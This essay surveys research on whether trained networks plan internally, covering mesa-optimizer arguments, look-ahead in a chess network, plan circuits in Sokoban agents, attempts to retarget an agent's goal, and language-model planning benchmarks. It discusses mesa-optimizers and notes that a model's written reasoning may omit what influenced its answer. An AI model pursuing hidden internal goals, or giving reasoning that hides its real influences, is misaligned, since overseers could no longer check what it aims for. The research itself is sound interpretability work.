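People who train a neural network specify less than the author of a planning program does. They choose its structure, its training data and a measure of success. An automatic procedure then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, until the network scores well. A trained network that plays a game well may have learned to search over the consequences of its moves or may have learned a good response to each kind of position. It is a consequentialist planner only if it searches over consequences.

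### Why training might produce search

In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued that training could produce a network that itself searches for actions that score well on some internal objective. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer. One of their reasons was that a single search procedure could work out responses to many different situations, which would be more compact than storing a response to each.

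John Wentworth argued in 2022 that training is more likely to find policies that take few parameters to implement. The remaining parameters can vary without breaking such a policy, so more of the network's possible settings implement it. If one policy fixes 1,000 bits of the parameters and an equally successful one fixes 1,020, about a million times as many settings implement the first. Wentworth adds that solving a large problem usually means solving smaller ones along the way. One procedure that accepts any subgoal takes less space than a separate procedure for each, so he expects training on varied tasks to produce general-purpose search, which also accepts new goals.

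Critics of this argument expect training to favour stored responses and specialised rules. A network usually trains on one objective, so it can build knowledge of that objective into every step. For example, a chess program's tables of solved endgames help it win, but they would be nearly useless if its goal were to keep as many pawns as possible. If shortcuts like these save a lot of computation, a network with them will outperform a general searcher of the same size.

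Besides compactness, networks are constrained by their depth. A short search procedure may take many steps to run, but most networks have a fixed number of layers, each of which does one stage of the computation. They can't complete a long search in a single pass, even if the procedure takes few parameters. We therefore have to examine a particular network to find out what it has learned.

### Reading and changing a prediction

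A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. To find out whether the activations contain a prediction, researchers train a probe, a small program, to extract the prediction from them. The probe might compute the prediction itself, so researchers compare it with probes trained on only the raw input or on the activations of an untrained network.

A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. For example, a network that decides when to water a field might take in a weather forecast. A probe could predict the harvest from the network's activations, because the weather affects the harvest, even if the network watered every season regardless of the forecast.

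Researchers also change a network's activations and observe what it does. If the network acts on a predicted route, changing the activations to represent that route as blocked should make it take a different one. This is an intervention in the causal-modelling sense, with the network as the system. A change of route would not show that the network plans, because planning requires comparing options, and the network could follow a single predicted route without comparing it with any other.

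### Chess without a search program

A network can play strong chess without running a search program. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used the chess program Stockfish to evaluate every legal move in each position from 10 million human games, about 15 billion moves in all. They trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these evaluations. During a game, the network estimates the value of each legal move, and the program plays the move with the highest estimate.

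The network reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, and only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so it can't have memorised the answers. Search still helps, though, because in the paper's tournament another network, Leela Chess Zero, was rated 2,292 when it chose moves in a single pass and 2,858 when it guided a search of 400 simulations per move.

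In what Ruoss and colleagues call amortised planning, Stockfish did the searching beforehand and the network learned to approximate the results. Their tests don't show how the network does this. It might look ahead internally when it estimates a move's value, or recognise patterns that tend to go with good moves.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the part of Leela that gives each legal move a probability without any outside search. They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version didn't, because simple rules were less likely to be enough to solve them. The network has 15 layers, and each layer has a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. The researchers guessed that the network would store information about a future move at the square where the piece would land.

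The third move is the player's own next move after the opponent's reply, counting each player's turn as one move. To test whether this move mattered, the researchers altered each puzzle slightly, such as by adding or removing a piece, so that the network's preferred move changed. They then copied the activations for one square from the altered puzzle into the original. Copying the third move's landing square at a middle layer typically had an effect large enough to cut a 50% probability of the correct first move to 13%. Copying the most influential other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, would cut it only to about 37%.

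They also found a component that carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in this component to zero had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 18% or lower. A probe could read the third move from the activations 92% of the time, compared with 15% for an untrained network.

This is good evidence that the network looks ahead in difficult positions, but Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether it compares different lines of play. Cruz (2025) tested this in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, using 609 puzzles with an alternative line. Interfering with squares important to one line often made the network choose the other. He also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh seemed close to the limit of how far the network looks ahead.

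The network seems to have several partly specialised ways of looking ahead, which falls short of the single reusable procedure that Wentworth's argument predicts. The component that mattered most in puzzles where the opponent immediately captures the piece that just moved was much less important in other kinds of puzzle, though it also helped with the fifth and seventh moves.

### When look-ahead loses to habit

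A network can find the best move internally and still not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which Leela would have played the winning move if stopped at an intermediate layer, but its final output was a different move. When they repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles, the look-ahead worked much as usual.

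The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles, and in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move instead. The network has a second output that estimates the chance of winning from a position. In 97.0% of the puzzles, this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play, which usually works well. They altered the activations at a late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, and the network then solved 71.7% of the puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 that it had previously failed and to fail 129 that it had previously solved. These results support their explanation, although they didn't identify how the network implements the preference.

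The result resembles the experiments in which a rat kept pressing a lever for food it no longer wanted. An agent can correctly predict what its actions will lead to while a habit controls what it does. Finding look-ahead in a network therefore doesn't show that the network always takes the action with the best predicted result, and in thousands of these positions it did not.

### Plans in Sokoban networks

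Longer plans are easier to study in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes every box in a small warehouse onto a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a recurrent network called DRC to play the game by trial and error. They didn't give it a model of the game or a search procedure, yet it solved more levels when it had extra time to compute before its first move.

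Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for every square of the board, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it and the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Drawn as arrows, these predictions formed routes from the boxes to the targets. The probes did far better than probes given only the board.

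The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels the network began with an obvious route, then replaced it with a longer one, apparently after detecting that the first was blocked. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, the routes they read from its activations predicted its later actions more accurately.

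They then tried to change the plan by altering the agent's activations. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box by either. The agent normally took the short route. They altered its activations to represent the short route as one it would never use and to point it towards the start of the long one. They counted the attempt as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

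| Layer altered | Agent's route, probe's pattern | Agent's route, random pattern | Box's route, probe's pattern | Box's route, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random changes of the same size worked much less often, so the agent seems to act on the routes that the probes detect.

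In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how a DRC network makes these plans. The network's memory has 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square, and 59 of them store paths. A high number in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. When they erased the information these 59 channels carried over from earlier steps, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

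The network's parameters extend each path one square at a time and turn it when it can't continue straight. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which travel back along the path and erase it, so that another path can replace it. The parameters contain part of a transition model, because they encode which square a push leads to. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but after Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the path-extending parameters by 1.4, it solved a 40-by-40 level.

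The researchers conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer. The evidence that it builds plans, revises them and acts on them is about as strong as any for a trained network. It is less clear whether the network compares plans using a utility function. Training subtracted 0.1 from its reward for every step, but the path channels don't record how long a path is. The network usually takes the shorter of two paths because that path connects to the target first, and the researchers could exploit this to make it take the longer one. This is closer to searching for any route that works, as in backward chaining, than to adding up scores.

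The DRC network's planning also differs from the search methods that programmers use. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that the network's thinking time is unrelated to the number of states A* would have to explore. The path-extending mechanism suits Sokoban well because a push affects only neighbouring squares, but it may not work for problems without this property.

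### Trying to give a trained agent a new goal

A DRC network can handle new target positions in every level, as a route planner handles new destinations. But Sokoban has few other kinds of goal, so it is a poor test of whether a learned search can serve different kinds. Wentworth has proposed a more direct test, which he calls retargeting the search and which would also be a way to control AI systems. If a network contains general-purpose search, researchers could find where it stores its current goal and replace that goal with another.

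There is some evidence that simple goals can be changed this way. In 2023 Ulisse Mini and colleagues found activations in a maze-solving network that represented something it tended to move towards, and they could change its behaviour by altering them. In *Searching for Goals*, Thomas Bush tried the idea on an agent with more to do. The agent was a network with about 5 million parameters, trained for a billion steps to play Craftax, a two-dimensional game based on Minecraft. It had to survive, fight monsters, gather resources and make tools.

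Bush first trained probes to predict the agent's current goal from its activations. They were accurate, but so were probes given only the agent's surroundings and possessions. Using the first probes' patterns to alter the activations didn't make the agent pursue other goals.

He had more success with the parameters. He trained copies of the agent further, each with a different reward, such as one only for killing cows. He then transplanted the parameters that had changed most in a copy into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million parameters was enough for the original to match the retrained copy on the new task.

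This shows that a small part of the network can determine what the agent pursues, but it doesn't amount to retargeting a search. Each new goal required separate training, and Bush found no common set of "goal parameters" that he could adjust to give the agent any goal. He thinks the transplants strengthened reflexes the agent already had, such as attacking a cow when one is near. He concludes that the agent has reflexes that depend on its goals, but no long-range reasoning that anyone can redirect.

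A stored goal would have been hard to find in the first part of the experiment in any case, because an agent in Craftax can usually tell what to do next from what it sees and carries, and so has little need to keep a goal in memory. The probes could also detect only goals that the network represents in a simple way. The experiment is therefore evidence about small agents in games like this one, and a larger network trained on more varied goals might differ.

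### Language models on planning problems

A user can change a language model's goal by typing a new request, but getting a plan that works is harder. In 2023 Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues gave language models simple block-stacking problems, and GPT-4 solved only about a third of them. When they replaced words like "stack" with unrelated ones, GPT-4 solved almost none, even though the problems had the same structure and would be no harder for a classical planner. Many researchers concluded that language models imitated plans in their training data instead of working them out.

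These problems were small, with at most five blocks in the standard set, and later models have done much better. In July 2025, *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* compared nine language models with the planner Fast Downward on five types of problem. It found the language models promising but concluded that they needed to be combined with classical planners to work consistently.

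Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, ran a harder test, generating 360 new problems of eight types from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Some had up to 477 blocks and needed plans of more than 1,000 steps. Each language model received the same formal description as the classical planners, along with two worked examples from other types of problem and a list of common mistakes. The models couldn't use tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes per problem. In a disguised version of the problems, random strings replaced all the names.

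| Program | Solved, plain names | Solved, disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |

The best language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved slightly more problems than the winners of the 2023 competition, but its lead depends on the mix of problems. It solved 44 of the 45 problems about making sandwiches for children and all 45 about collecting spanners and tightening nuts, while the classical planner Scorpion Maidu solved 23 and 30. Scorpion Maidu did better on planetary rovers, solving 31 problems to Gemini's 16, and on Sokoban, solving 22 levels to Gemini's 15. It would have won overall if the test had included more rover problems and fewer spanner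 problems.

The classical planners also solve many of these problems within seconds on one processor, whereas just loading DeepSeek-R1 takes more than 1,000 gigabytes of specialised memory. The test accepted any valid plan, but according to Corrêa and colleagues, classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest one.

Disguising the names now matters much less than it did. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often recognised the disguised problems. It identified four of the eight types, including Sokoban, from their structure alone. But its total fell by seven both in the types it recognised (from 104 to 97) and in those it didn't (from 141 to 134), so recognising a familiar problem can't be the main reason for its success.

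### Correct plans and internal search

These results show that language models can plan, if planning means producing valid plans for new problems, but they don't show that the models search. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often solved block-stacking problems with a simple recipe that starts by putting every block on the table. A program following this recipe could write a correct 1,000-step plan without comparing any alternatives. Language models did best on problems with repetitive plans, where such recipes work well.

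Sokoban is a better test of search because no simple recipe solves it in general. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved a third of the 45 levels, and 14 when the names were disguised. So the model probably does some kind of search, at least on these problems.

If so, the search may take place in the text it writes. A reasoning model writes at length before it answers, and everything it has written becomes part of its input. It can write down a possible move, work out what follows, notice a problem and go back, even if no single pass through the network looks far ahead. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more when the names were disguised, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens (words or parts of words). This is consistent with a longer search, but the model could also have used the extra text to keep track of meaningless names.

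Whether the search is in the text or in the activations matters to anyone who wants to check what the system is aiming for, but not to a user who only wants a good plan. We can read a written search, although the text may leave out things that influenced the answer. To find a search inside the network, we would need tests like those on Leela and DRC, and Corrêa and colleagues' experiments didn't include any.

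### Planning ahead within a text

Language models write one token at a time, but they may prepare for later ones. In 2023 Koyena Pal and colleagues showed that a model's activations at one token contain some information about tokens beyond the next one. As Jenner and colleagues point out, that study didn't focus on whether this information affects the next token. The information might not affect it, since anything that makes a phrase likely also makes the phrase's later tokens predictable.

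Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a language model plans ahead in 2025 by intervening on Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote rhyming couplets. When the first line ended in "grab it", the model's activations represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings before it began the second line. Normally it wrote a line that ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the activations for "rabbit", it wrote one that ended in "habit". When they inserted the activations for "green", it wrote a different line that led naturally to "green".

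Here the model represents a result, considers more than one candidate, and chooses earlier words to fit. This is backward chaining on a small scale, and changing the goal redirected it. But the plan was only one line long, and the model's training data included a lot of rhyming verse. We can't tell from this experiment whether the same mechanism could organise a plan with hundreds of steps, or one whose goal is an event outside the text.

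### Language models as world models

To plan for events outside the text, a language model has to predict the results of its actions. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained language models to make these predictions. Given the history of an agent's interaction with a computer system and the agent's latest action, the models predict the system's response. For example, when an agent runs a program, a model may predict that the program will crash because it needs too much memory. The training data came from more than 10 million recorded interactions in seven settings, including web searches, software engineering and Android phones.

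The Qwen Team reports that its models made better predictions than leading general-purpose language models. The team built both the models and the benchmark, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

A user can also set conditions in words, which looks like an intervention on the model. One of the paper's sample instructions is to simulate a computer with only 2 gigabytes of free disk space. But the same instruction also specifies that installing a certain program should fail partway through, and includes the error message, so the model can follow it without working out what a nearly full disk would cause.

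A planner could use a model like this to predict the outcome of each of several actions and then choose the best action, as in Armstrong's example of a program that consults an oracle. The Qwen Team instead mainly used its models to simulate thousands of environments for training agents, and trained models in prediction before training them to act. Both methods improved the agents' performance, and in some tests agents trained with simulation did better than agents trained only in real environments. Learning to predict consequences therefore helps a language model act well, but these gains could come from better-informed habits as easily as from comparing predicted outcomes before each action.
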